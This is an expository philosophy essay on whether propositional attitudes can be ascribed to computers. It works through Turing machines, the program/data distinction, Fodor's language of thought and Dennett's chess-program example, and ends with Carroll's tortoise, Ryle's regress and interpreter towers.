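# Program and data in attributing attitudes to computers: which rules must be written down and which may be built in or emergent

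## What are a program, its data and a propositional attitude?

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or intending that something is the case. People ascribe these states to one another and to machines, as when they say that a phone thinks it is still in Paris or that a printer wants a new cartridge. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether any such description of a computer can be literally true, and what inside the machine would make it true.

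A computer follows rules that operate on symbols. Roughly, the rules are its program and the symbols are its data. Programmers use this distinction daily, and much of the argument depends on it. Some philosophers look for a machine's beliefs among its data. Others attribute beliefs based on patterns in what the machine does, whether or not anything inside it states them explicitly. Judging between these views requires a more exact idea of what a program is, which is easiest to get from a machine simple enough to describe completely.

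### Rules and symbols in a Turing machine

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined a machine with a paper tape running through it. Each square of the tape holds one symbol or is blank, and the machine scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions, which textbooks now call states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next, which may include printing or erasing a symbol, moving one square left or right, and changing state.

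Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It has four states and starts in state 1 on a blank tape. This is its complete table:

| State | Scanned square | Prints | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | nothing | right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | 1 | right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | nothing | right | 1 |

After one step the tape holds a single 0. The second step skips a square, the third prints a 1, and the fourth skips another square and puts the machine back in state 1, where the cycle starts over. (Turing left every other square free for rough notes, which more complicated machines need.)

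The table is the program, meaning the rules by which the machine changes its symbols, whether or not those rules are themselves stored as symbols. A data structure is a symbol, or an arrangement of symbols, that the machine reads, writes and changes according to those rules; here it is the row of 0s and 1s. A tokening is the physical occurrence of a symbol at a particular time, so the first step tokens a 0 and the third tokens a 1. The machine always follows the rule "in state 3, print a 1", but nothing on the tape expresses that rule.

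This machine never reads anything it has printed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a table for one that does, which adds two numbers. A number *n* appears on the tape as *n* + 1 copies of the symbol 1, with a 0 between the two numbers. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts at the left end of four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. It erases the leftmost 1, moves right, turns the separating 0 into a 1, then goes back and erases one more 1 from the left. Eight 1s remain, which stand for 7. The same table adds other numbers if they are put on the tape instead.

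### One string, two interpreters

Turing's next move was to turn the table itself into marks. Write state 1 as D followed by one A, state 2 as D followed by two As, and so on. Write a blank as D, the figure 0 as DC and the figure 1 as DCC, and use R for a move to the right. The line for state 3 then comes out as DAAADDCCRDAAAA: in state 3, on a blank, print 1, move right, go into state 4. Now replace A by 1, C by 2, D by 3, R by 5 and the semicolon that ends each line by 7. The whole machine becomes a single number:

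31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317

A universal machine takes a description like this, written in letters at the beginning of its tape, and computes whatever the described machine would compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Turing machines describes the procedure. The first region of the tape holds the other machine's rules, and the second holds a running record of what would be on that machine's tape, which square it would be scanning and what state it would be in. The universal machine finds the latest state and scanned symbol in the record and compares that pair with the opening of each rule in turn until it finds a match. It then marks the operations in the matching rule and copies out a new record with those changes made. If the latest record shows the four-state machine in state 3 on a blank, the search ends at DAAADDCCRDAAAA, and the new record has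 an extra 1 and shows the machine in state 4.

All of this consists of comparing, marking and copying letters. Turing developed the design from a machine that has another machine's rules "written somewhere within itself". If those rules can be exchanged for others, the result is close to the universal machine.

An interpreter is a mechanism or program that reads stored instructions and carries them out. The universal machine is a pure example. It still has its own table of rules, which is not on its tape, and an interpreter can't avoid having some rules of this kind.

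Practical computers came to use the same arrangement. Piccinini recalls in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that programming some early computers meant plugging in cables by hand, so a new rule required new wiring. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 design report, starts with a similar contrast between a special-purpose machine, whose instructions are part of its construction, and an all-purpose machine, which needs somewhere to store its orders and a unit to execute them. It adds that one memory can hold both orders and numbers if the orders are written as numbers and the machine can somehow tell the two apart.

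This is the stored-program idea, which was also central to John von Neumann's design for the EDVAC, one of the earliest modern computers. Von Neumann probably knew Turing's results, but historians have objected to the popular story that Turing simply invented the computer.

The condition about telling an order from a number can't be met by examining the digits alone, because they can be the same in both cases. A universal machine that accepts descriptions in digits will treat the long number above as a program and output 0s and 1s, while an adding machine will treat it as a 47-digit quantity and add something to it. The same is true of ordinary files. An editor that checks spelling treats a Python script as text, and the Python interpreter runs it as a program. The interpreter is in turn a file that a backup tool copies just as it copies a photograph. Whether a string is program or data therefore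 depends on what interprets it.

Once the interpreter is fixed, the distinction between program and data depends on cause and effect, not on who is looking. Suppose the universal machine is running the four-line table. If someone changes DCC to DC in one rule in the first region, every new figure from then on is a 0. If someone instead changes an old 1 to a 0 in the second region, the record has one wrong figure, but the new figures still alternate between 0 and 1.

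An engineer with no prior opinion could use this method to find out which region holds the rules. Both regions contain data structures, since the universal machine reads and marks both by following its own table, but only the first contains symbols that the machine also carries out as rules. Anyone who says that a machine's beliefs are in its data therefore has to name the interpreter before the claim is definite enough to test.

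### Believing that something is so

Sentences that ascribe propositional attitudes share a form, as in "S believes that P", "S hopes that P" and "S intends that P". S is the subject and P is the proposition, which can be true or false. Someone can have different attitudes toward the same proposition. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Angie, who may believe that David stole a candy bar or may only hope that he did.

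"Believe" has two senses, occurrent and dispositional. An occurrent attitude is active in current reasoning or action. For example, someone running for the nine o'clock train has an occurrent belief that it leaves at nine. A dispositional attitude is one that a person has while it is inactive. For example, a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France.

The dispositional sense covers different kinds of attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) contrasts the memory of a surprise party on one's 24th birthday with the belief that lions don't eat with knives and forks, or that 13652 divided by 4 is 3413. The memory is plausibly stored somewhere. Most people would say they had always held the belief about lions, though the thought may never have occurred to them before.

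What does having a belief consist in? The representational theory of mind gives an answer that fits computers unusually well. For belief, its standard form is:

> S believes that P if and only if S stands in the belief relation to an inner symbol that means that P.

Hoping and wanting involve different relations to a symbol than believing does. Defenders of the theory usually explain these relations by what the system does with the symbol. A belief symbol might typically come from perception, feed into inference, and combine with desires to produce action. Philosophers use "belief box" as shorthand for whatever computational role makes a stored symbol function as a belief rather than as a desire or an unused string. The box need not be an actual compartment. For example, a delivery robot could store the string "the door is open", with the same meaning, either among the records its planner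 uses as facts or on its list of goals. In the first case the robot drives toward the doorway, and in the second it pushes the door.

Relating the believer to a proposition through a symbol helps explain how a belief can cause action. A proposition is an abstract object, and it is hard to see how an abstract object could move an arm or a wheel. A tokened symbol is physical, so it can have effects, and if the system is set up well, those effects will suit what the symbol means.

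The words "if and only if" commit the theory to two claims, either of which could be false while the other is true. Read from left to right, the formula requires a symbol for every belief, so a machine that believed something no symbol in it expressed would be a counterexample. Read from right to left, it makes having a suitable symbol in the right relation enough for belief, so a machine that had such a symbol in that relation without having the belief would also be a counterexample.

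In his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor combined the representational theory with claims about what the inner symbols are like. The language of thought hypothesis is that thinking consists in operations on inner symbols with sentence-like structure. Complex symbols are built from simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. If A means that Gail is tall and B means that Alan is bald, then "A and B" means that Gail is tall and Alan is bald. The operations respond to this structure. For example, a rule might take any string of the form "X and Y" and write down X. The rule uses only the shape of the string, not what X or Y means, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. A mechanism that reacts only to the shapes of its symbols could therefore go from thought to thought in a way that makes sense.

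The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the language of thought hypothesis notes that some philosophers accept the representational theory, on which attitudes are relations to inner representations, but deny or take no stand on the claim that these representations have a sentence-like structure. The entry also stresses that the hypothesis is mainly an empirical claim about how minds work. Its defenders do not usually offer it as an analysis of what the word "belief" means.

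That leaves it open to empirical refutation, and Piccinini argues that neuroscience has already ruled out the classical version, in which the brain performs digital operations on digital symbols. He thinks the evidence favours language-like representations that neurons process in their own, nondigital way. If he is right, this counts against Fodor's account of people. It matters much less for a digital computer, which is built to have discrete symbols. The hard question for the computer is whether having such symbols in the right role amounts to believing anything.

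### Three ways for a machine to have a rule

Much of what a machine reliably does has no inner symbol behind it, as the four-state machine showed. Rules also come in more than one kind, and a household thermostat has examples of each.

A thermostat's owner enters a schedule, and the thermostat stores a line that sets the target to 20 degrees at seven on weekdays. A chip reads the line and acts on it. The line is an explicit, or written, rule, which means it is stored as a symbol structure that the machine reads and applies. Editing the line changes the heating.

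Suppose a circuit in the thermostat compares the room temperature with the target and closes a relay when the room is colder. The rule "When the room is below the target, turn on the boiler" is then hard-wired, or built in. The circuit carries out the rule, but no symbol in the thermostat states it, and changing the rule requires altering the circuit. Another manufacturer might put the same rule in stored code. The two thermostats could behave identically, so one would have to look inside to tell them apart.

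The boiler also comes on more often on windy days, and the owner could use this to predict the gas bill. But the thermostat has no wind gauge, no line about wind, and no other part that is there to respond to wind. Wind cools the house faster, so the temperature drops below the target sooner and the ordinary switching circuit turns the boiler on. Such a rule is emergent, meaning that it is a true generalisation about a machine's behaviour that no symbol states and no single mechanism is there to carry out. The word "implicit" covers any rule that is not explicit, so it applies both to the rule built into the relay and to the rule about wind. Using one word for both is harmless for some purposes, but less so when someone wants to know what in the machine a belief could be, because one can point to the relay but not to a part that carries out the wind rule.

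People will say that such a thermostat thinks it is Sunday, when its calendar is a day out, or that it wants the house at 20 degrees, and someone might add that it hates the wind. The first remark is based on a wrong date in memory, the second on a stored number and a circuit, and the third only on a pattern in its behaviour. These remarks are easy to dismiss as a manner of speaking. It is harder to dismiss the remark that a chess program "thinks" it should bring its queen out early, when this description helps an opponent win and no line in the program states any such thing. Which of these can ground the claim that a machine believes or wants something: a rule written down inside it, a rule built into its workings, or a rule that is only a pattern in what it does?

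## Does a chess program believe it should bring its queen out early?

The example of the queen comes from *A Cure for the Common Code?* (Dennett, 1977), a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought* by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett recalled the designer of a chess-playing program criticising a rival program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early." This is usually a mistake, because the opponent can attack the queen with less valuable pieces and gain time whenever it has to retreat. The remark was also useful for predicting the program's play, since the designer said that anyone who played it could count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet the program had no symbol, at any of its many levels of representation, that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

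Dennett thought that Fodor moved too quickly from everyday explanations to psychological theories. "The dog bit me because he thought I was someone else" is an everyday explanation. A theorist might say that a routine in the dog's brain launched an attack after perceptual analysis produced a false hypothesis about who was there. Fodor took these to be much the same kind of explanation, so that accepting the everyday remark meant accepting something like the theory. But one can accept the remark that a chess program believes it should bring its queen out early even though nothing in the program corresponds to it. Dennett saw no reason to expect everyday remarks about people to correspond more directly to what happens in their brains.

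The chess program can be used to argue against the representational theory only with two premises: the program really thinks it should get its queen out early, and no symbol in it means this. If both are true, the program is a counterexample to one half of the theory's "if and only if", the claim that a system thinks something only if it contains a symbol that means it. Anyone with access to the code can check the second premise. It is much less clear what would settle the first, beyond the fact that describing the program this way helps people beat it.

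### A program with no line about queens

Dennett did not describe how the rival program worked, but a program with the same habit is easy to design. One such program would try each of its legal moves, count how many legal moves it would have if it could move again at once, and play the move with the highest count. It would ignore what the opponent might do. Chess programmers call this count mobility, so we can call this the mobility program.

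Let it play White, and suppose that each side has started by advancing the pawn in front of its king two squares. (Chess players write this 1.e4 e5.) White now has 29 legal moves. These are the counts for five of them:

| White's second move | Legal moves afterwards | Made by the queen | Made by other pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.Qh5 (queen to the edge of the board) | 39 | 13 | 26 |
| 2.Qg4 (queen one square short of the edge) | 39 | 14 | 25 |
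| 2.d4 (pawn in front of the queen advances two squares) | 38 | 6 | 32 |
| 2.Qf3 (queen two squares out) | 38 | 15 | 23 |
| 2.Nf3 (knight comes out) | 27 | 1 | 26 |

The two moves that score 39 both bring the queen out, so the program will bring it out however it breaks the tie. No other move scores more than 33. The knight move, which most chess teachers would recommend, scores badly because the knight blocks the queen and a pawn.

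The same thing happens in other openings. If the game starts with both queen's pawns advancing two squares, the mobility program plays its queen to d3, which gives a count of 42, while advancing the king's pawn would give 38. A queen can move any distance in eight directions, so getting it clear of its own pawns adds more moves than almost anything else. This advantage comes from the chess pieces and the board. The code needs a general procedure for working out how each piece moves, but it has no line that recommends moving the queen early.

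An opponent who knows the habit can exploit it. After 2.Qg4, Black can bring a knight to f6, a natural developing move that also attacks the queen. The mobility program then plays 3.d4, which has a count of 46, and leaves the queen to be captured. Dennett's rival program must have played better than this, since its queen survived long enough to be chased.

A second program, the instructed program, has the same scoring but also stores the line "move the queen on move two". Its interpreter reads this line and considers only queen moves on that turn. After 1.e4 e5 both programs choose from the same two queen moves, and someone watching the game might have no reason to describe them differently.

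The two programs respond differently to a change in scoring. Suppose a programmer changes the count to leave out queen moves. The mobility program now plays 2.d4, which has the highest figure in the last column, 32. The instructed program still brings its queen out, to h5, which has the highest count among the queen moves. If the programmer also deletes the stored line, the instructed program plays 2.d4 as well. The mobility program has no such line, and the programmer stopped it from bringing its queen out early by changing the rule for counting moves.

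The rule about the queen is explicit in the instructed program but emergent in the mobility program, like the thermostat's rule about wind. The mobility program does have an explicit rule, to choose the move with the highest count, and it has data structures for the board, the candidate moves and their scores.

Programmers often describe their designs in terms of beliefs and aims. Dennett explained why this can be harmless in another essay, *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*. A designer who wants a computer to understand questions in English begins by dividing the job among imaginary assistants, such as an evaluator and a rememberer, each with its own information and goals. The designer then divides each assistant into less clever ones, and continues until each is simple enough for a machine to replace, such as one that picks the larger of two numbers. If the program runs, no part of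 it needs the intelligence the designer first assumed.

A remark such as "the evaluator thinks Black is winning" would then describe an identifiable part of the program. The remark about the queen is different, because nobody wrote any part of the mobility program to bring the queen out.

### Fodor's reply: rules and data structures

Fodor discussed the case in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. As he understood it, the program acts on the principle about its queen. So he did not defend the representational theory by calling the belief merely dispositional, like the belief that lions don't eat with knives and forks. A belief that the program acts on seems to be just the sort the theory ought to cover.

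Fodor answered that the theory treats rules and data structures differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the standard reply to cases like Dennett's. A machine's rules may be explicit or implicit, and some have to be hard-wired. Human reasoning seems to work this way too. Someone who knows that the museum shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday will conclude that it is shut today. They follow a rule of inference but needn't represent it.

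Data structures have to be explicit because the rules operate on them. The mobility program ranks 2.Qh5 above 2.d4 by comparing their mobility counts, 39 and 38. Both numbers must have a physical form in the machine for it to do this. Its record of the board must have one too. If the record wrongly shows a pawn in front of the queen, the count changes, and the move may change too.

Fodor summed up the requirement in the slogan "no intentional causation without explicit representation". In philosophy, "intentional" means "about something", so the slogan means that if a thought has effects because of what it is about, a symbol with that content must actually occur. His 1975 book had a broader slogan, "no computation without representation". The later one requires symbols only for the contents of thoughts that actually occur in someone's reasoning and play a causal part in it.

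Whether Fodor's theory requires a chess program to have a symbol for the thought that the queen should come out early then depends on how the program works. The instructed program consults a statement about the queen while choosing a move, so it must contain that statement. The mobility program chooses its move by comparing counts. The thought never occurs as a step in that process, so the theory doesn't require a symbol for it.

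This reply preserves much of the representational theory. Dennett's example gives no reason to doubt that the program needs explicit symbols for the board and the moves it is comparing. The example also doesn't show that a machine could play chess without any inner representations, and Dennett himself said that the rival program had many.

The reply is less convincing about the queen. One reason for allowing implicit rules is that a machine can't have all its rules written down. But that is a reason to expect hard-wired rules, and the mobility program's rule about the queen is emergent. The encyclopedia entry says that such emergent rules are not enough to undermine the language of thought hypothesis. That is right if the rule is only a pattern in the program's play, but if the program also believes it, the representational theory still has to explain how it can do so without a symbol.

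Fodor allowed that a program like this acts on the principle that the queen should come out early, but this is also doubtful. Its moves conform to that principle, but it chooses them by the principle that it should maximize its legal moves, and it stops bringing the queen out early when another move would leave it more legal moves. If "acts on" only means "behaves in accordance with", the program does act on the queen principle, but this gives no reason to think that the principle is part of its reasoning.

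### Does it have the attitude or not?

Dennett's case leaves a defender of the representational theory with an awkward choice. If the mobility program does think it should get its queen out early, the theory's "if and only if" is false as it stands. If the program doesn't think so, the case doesn't refute the theory, but the designer said something false that helps people win games.

In effect, Fodor and his defenders deny that the program has an attitude of the kind the theory is chiefly about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view, attitudes that are actual episodes in reasoning need explicit symbols. Dispositional attitudes can be explained as what follows, by some suitable principle, from the attitudes that are explicit. This makes the theory weaker than the formula that requires a symbol for every attitude. The belief about the queen fits neither part of the account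 very well. It isn't an episode in the mobility program's reasoning, and it isn't a consequence that the program could draw from its data, since the program has no way to draw conclusions about chess strategy. (Whether a machine can believe things it has never stored is a large question of its own.)

A defender can therefore say that the designer described the program's play correctly and was wrong only if they meant to report a thought. This seems reasonable for a chess program, since few people would mind learning that "it thinks it should get its queen out early" was a figure of speech.

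It is harder to say the same about people. If a woman interrupts everybody, arrives late to other people's meetings and gets annoyed when anyone is late to hers, her colleagues may say that she thinks her time is worth more than theirs. She may never have had this thought, and the pattern may come from several unrelated habits. Still, many people would call the remark true, and might call it one of the most important truths about her. If the representational theory implies that the remark is false, it contradicts part of the everyday psychology that Fodor wanted to defend.

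The theory can do without some attributions of this kind. The encyclopedia entry points out that a scientific psychology need not preserve everyday categories exactly. It would be enough for Fodor's purposes if the science found states recognisably like beliefs and desires that play roughly the same part in explanations. The loss is more serious the more everyday talk about belief resembles the remark about the queen, and Dennett suspected that a lot of it does. We can't settle this from the chess program, because it is a single example and nobody has shown that it is typical of human beliefs.

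### The intentional stance

Dennett's own view avoids the choice by denying that a belief needs a matching inner symbol. He calls his approach the intentional stance, also the title of his 1987 book. To take this stance toward something is to treat it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks that if this works reliably, the attribution is warranted and needs no further fact inside the machine to make it true.

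The stance saves a lot of work. To predict the mobility program's second move from its code, a person would have to try 29 moves and count the legal moves that follow each one. Someone who says "it wants its queen out" gets nearly the same answer at once. They need to assume only that the program's moves make sense given a mistaken belief about queens, not that it plays well.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that explaining what makes a mental description correct was a different job from describing inner mechanisms. Dennett defended him with a story about someone who thinks that a monthly bank statement records movements of cash among labelled boxes in a vault. When this person hears of an overdraft, he invents a theory of anti-dollars to explain what is in the box. What happens at the bank can be described mechanically, but a strange object in a vault isn't what makes the account overdrawn.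 Similarly, one might say that looking for the program's belief about its queen among its symbols is looking in the wrong place.

The comparison is limited because a real bank explicitly records an overdraft as a negative balance, and its computers read that record before they refuse a payment. The mobility program has no comparable record of its belief about the queen. So the bank example shows that a description can be true without a matching object in a box, but not that it can be true when nothing records it.

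Fodor's opposing view, which he called intentional realism, holds that beliefs and desires are real states that have definite contents and cause behaviour. In *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, Dennett (1988) agreed that everyday talk of belief and desire is enormously useful, but denied that this shows Fodor's realism is true. Even Paul Churchland, whom Dennett described as the most radical critic of such talk, accepted that it has systematic predictive power. Both sides therefore need to explain why the talk works. Dennett complained that Fodor had offered little more than the advice to keep beliefs and desires because we don't know how to give them up.

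Fodor held that there are inner states that can be true or false and that help to cause behaviour. The review also raises the possibility that such states exist but are not enough like beliefs and desires to vindicate common sense. The mobility program has states of this sort. Its count of 39 for 2.Qh5 can be right or wrong, and it causes the program to move the queen. But a count of legal moves is not the belief the designer was talking about. Finding explicit, working symbols in a machine therefore doesn't confirm what people say about its beliefs.

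Dennett still saw value in Fodor's project. He compared it with the early theory of genes, which treated genes as expressions in a language of inheritance written in DNA. He called that theory an oversimplification, but a very informative one, and thought biologists could hardly have found out where it fails without first taking it seriously. On this view, it makes sense to look for a symbol behind each belief, as long as one is prepared to give up the search.

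### Objections to prediction as the test

One objection to Dennett's view is that prediction often fails to pick out a single belief. The mobility program might believe it should get its queen out early, or that it should keep as many moves available as possible. Both descriptions predict an early queen move after 1.e4 e5. Fodor would say there must be a fact about which of these the program believes, if it believes either.

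A similar dispute arose over frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue at flies, and the state of its eye and brain that triggers this could be about flies or about small dark moving things. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, accepted that evolution leaves some room for choice between the two, and saw no problem in that. But he rejected the idea that a frog might really believe one thing when every consideration about how it functions favours saying that it believes another.

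For the chess program, more evidence favors "keep as many moves available as possible." This attribution also predicts 3.d4 after Black attacks the queen, whereas a player concerned only with using the queen might well do something else. It is therefore the better attribution by Dennett's own test, and it also corresponds to an explicit rule in the code. A supporter of Fodor could take some comfort from this, since attributions that predict better may tend to match what is written in the program. But this match isn't guaranteed, and an opponent with thirty seconds on the clock will still find the remark about the queen more useful.

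Another objection is that too many things would count as having beliefs if attributing beliefs only had to help with prediction. Dennett himself mentioned a diving bell that settles at a certain depth through smaller and smaller corrections, presumably without computing anything. We could predict where it will stop by saying that it wants to be at ten metres. The natural answer is that attributing a want adds nothing here, because weight and buoyancy give the same prediction with no more effort.

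That answer seems to make belief depend on who is predicting. A person who could count legal moves instantly would have no use for the remark about the queen, but the program surely doesn't lose a belief when that person plays it. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the patterns exist whether or not anyone uses them. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing everything, even if that description makes some mistakes. The mobility program's tendency to bring its queen out early passes this test. But the thermostat's response to wind passes too, and it is hard to see how the test alone could rule out the remark that the thermostat hates the wind.

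The hardest objection for Dennett to answer concerns causes. People use beliefs to explain actions as well as predict them, and they assume that a particular belief may influence someone on one occasion and not on another. Ramsey, Stich and Garon illustrate this with Inspector Clouseau in *Connectionism and Eliminativism* (1990), a paper about whether certain neural networks could contain beliefs as common sense understands them. Clouseau concludes that the butler did it. He may have relied on his belief that the train is out of service, his belief that the hotel is closed, or both. On the common-sense view, there is normally a fact about which beliefs he relied on, even if either one would have led him to the same conclusion.

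In the instructed program, the stored line about the queen restricted the choice to queen moves. Without that line, the program would have played 2.d4. The mobility program chose its queen move by comparing counts, so "because it thought it should get its queen out early" doesn't describe anything that took part in the choice. A listener would still learn from that explanation that the move is typical of the program, which is worth knowing.

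Dennett can reply that "because" doesn't always refer to a separate inner cause. A vase breaks because it is fragile, though its fragility isn't a separate part of it. But even this kind of explanation has to give the right expectations about what would happen if things were different. Someone who uses the remark about the queen as a guide to changing the program will search the code for an instruction to remove, and there is none. The remark is useful to an opponent, who only has to anticipate the moves, but a programmer who wants to cure the habit needs to know that it comes from the way the program counts.

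## Why can a machine not have all its rules written down?

The mobility program's code includes an explicit rule to play the move with the highest count. Something has to read that rule and act on it, and that something follows rules of its own. A programmer could write those down too, but then something would have to read them. Fodor's defenders therefore say that some of a machine's rules must be hard-wired. The argument is older than the electronic computer, and its best-known version is a comic dialogue.

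### Carroll's tortoise

Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published the dialogue in the journal *Mind* in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the tortoise asks Achilles to write down three sentences based on Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
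- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The tortoise accepts A and B, but says it doesn't yet accept that if both are true, Z must be true. It challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z.

Achilles asks the tortoise to accept the missing conditional, "If A and B are true, Z must be true". The tortoise agrees once Achilles has written it in his notebook as C. But someone could accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows from them. So Achilles adds D, "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true". The tortoise accepts D but still not Z, so Achilles has to add E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

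The tortoise accepts every sentence Achilles asks it to, but it never draws the conclusion that follows from them, and accepting another sentence can't replace that step. Even C was unnecessary, since the conclusion Z already follows from premises A and B.

Carroll ended with two puns and no explanation. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that a logical puzzle he had published the year before drew replies at once, but nobody replied to this one in his lifetime. Philosophers now treat it as a classic.

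### The tortoise as a machine

Suppose a machine's store holds two lines, "p" and "if p then q". Its only routine joins all the lines in the store with "and", then adds a new line saying that if all this is true, then q.

| Line | Contents | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 1 |
| 2 | if p then q | 2 |
| 3 | if p and (if p then q), then q | 4 |
| 4 | if lines 1, 2 and 3 (written out in full), then q | 8 |

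Each new line has twice as many letters as the one before, so the tenth line the routine adds has 2,048 letters. (Achilles keeps his lines shorter by using A, B and C as names for whole sentences.) The letter q occurs in every line after the first but never appears on a line by itself, so another program that searches the store for the line "q" will not find it, however long the routine has been running.

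We can now give the machine a second routine that looks for a line of the form "if X then Y", compares X with each of the other lines, and writes Y as a new line if it finds a match. In line 2, X is p, which matches line 1, so the routine writes "q". The machine doesn't need any of the longer conditionals. Logicians call this step modus ponens, or detachment, because it detaches Y from the conditional.

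A programmer could try to put this routine in the store too, as the line "whenever the store contains X and 'if X then Y', add Y". If nothing in the machine carries out such lines, this is one more sentence for the tortoise to accept. If the machine has an interpreter that carries out lines beginning with "whenever", it will produce q. Its rule of detachment is then explicit, and changing "add Y" to "add not-Y" would change its conclusions. But the interpreter has to check whether the line's condition holds and, if so, do what the rest of the line describes. That step is very like detachment, and no line in the store makes the interpreter do it.

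### Axioms and rules of inference

Logicians face the same choice when they design a formal system. An axiom is a sentence that anyone may write down at any point in a proof. A rule of inference allows a new sentence to be written when certain others are already there. To a large extent, one can replace the other. For example, a designer can replace a rule that allows X to follow from "X and Y" with the axiom "if X and Y, then X". Getting from "p and q" to p then takes an extra line for the axiom, followed by modus ponens.

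One standard system for "if" and "not" goes a long way in this direction. Modus ponens is its only rule, and its axioms are all the sentences with one of these three forms, where the arrow means "if … then":

1. X → (Y → X)
2. (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z))
3. (not-X → not-Y) → (Y → X)

Every logical truth about "if" and "not" has a proof from these, but the proofs can be long. Even "if p then p" takes five lines:

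1. p → ((p → p) → p), by the first form.
2. (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)), by the second form.
3. (p → (p → p)) → (p → p), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2.
4. p → (p → p), by the first form.
5. p → p, by modus ponens from lines 4 and 3.

Systems of natural deduction, which Gerhard Gentzen developed in the 1930s, have no axioms but more rules. One rule lets a person assume X, derive Y, and conclude "if X then Y", which proves "if p then p" almost immediately.

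A designer can therefore do without axioms, but not without rules. In a system with no rules, every line of a proof has to be a premise or an axiom. Suppose the premises are "p" and "if p then q". Then q is not a premise, and it can't be an axiom, because an axiom of logic has to be true whatever its letters stand for, and q might stand for something false. So q can't appear in any proof from these premises, even if the system has infinitely many axioms. As the tortoise showed, adding "if p and (if p then q), then q" as an axiom makes no difference.

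### Ryle's regress and Fodor's answer

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) extended the argument from logic to intelligent action in general. He argued against the view that to do something intelligently, a person must first consider a proposition about how to do it. People can also consider a proposition well or badly. If they must do this intelligently too, they must first consider another proposition about how to consider the first, and so on, and could never begin.

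One of Ryle's examples is a chess player who memorises and can recite every maxim a stronger player can teach him. He may still play stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. If the stronger player gives him a further maxim about when to use the others, he has to apply that one as well. Ryle also described a pupil who accepts one conditional after another but can't see that the conclusion follows. He credited this puzzle to Carroll and said he had met no successful attempt to solve it. In his view, someone who knows a rule of inference is able to go from some truths to others, rather than possessing an extra truth.

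The regress threatened psychological theories that explain skills by stored instructions. Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, defended such theories with a deliberately silly example. A little man in a person's head keeps a library of instructions. When the person wants to tie their shoes, the little man fetches the volume on shoe-tying, reads that the left hand should take the left end of the lace, and presses the button labelled with that instruction, which moves the hand through wheels and levers.

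An obvious objection is that the little man needs instructions for reading the book. Fodor replied that the instructions provide the explanation, while the little man only stands in for psychological mechanisms that nobody can yet describe. The instructions also come to an end. They break an action down into smaller and smaller ones until they reach what Fodor called elementary operations, which the nervous system performs without instructions, as the mechanism behind the button does. A list of steps can explain how a person ties a shoe, but only physiology could explain how the nervous system performs an elementary operation. Explanations end in much the same way for Dennett, whose designer divides up imaginary assistants until a machine can replace each one.

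Fodor also saw that doing something well can't require a separate set of instructions. If speaking Latin well had its own instructions, separate from those for speaking Latin, then following those instructions well would need a third set, and so on. Fodor concluded that the good speaker does the same thing as the poor one, but does it better.

This answers Ryle if he meant that stored instructions can never guide behaviour. His regress requires every act of consulting an instruction to be intelligent, and pressing a labelled button needn't be. Both men accept that some things get done without prior instruction, but they disagree about whether an intelligent action must depend on instructions.

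Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, thinks that Fodor's answer gives up what made his theory attractive, which was that people do sometimes deliberate by listing their options and weighing the consequences. People can deliberate well or badly, so deliberation can't be what makes action intelligent in general. Fodor avoids the regress by replacing deliberation with a mechanism that has little in common with it, and Tanney sees no remaining reason to suppose that this mechanism exists.

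She is right that escaping a regress isn't evidence for a theory. Fodor needs independent evidence that people have stored instructions, and he thought cognitive psychology provided it. Computers are an easier case, because programmers put the instructions in the machine and can point to them.

### A tower of interpreters

A computer may have several layers of interpreter. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) gives the example of a program in BASIC, a simple programming language. The BASIC interpreter that runs the program is itself a program in machine language. A microcode program runs the machine language by breaking each instruction into signals for the parts of the processor.

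If someone writes the mobility program in BASIC, one of its lines will compare the count for a new move with the best count so far. The interpreter carries out that line using a machine instruction that compares two numbers. The microcode sends the numbers 39 and 38 to a circuit whose output voltages depend on which is larger. The circuit doesn't look up how to compare them. Des Rivières and Smith write in a fuller draft of the paper that the hardware runs one level of such a tower, and that at that point there is no further program.

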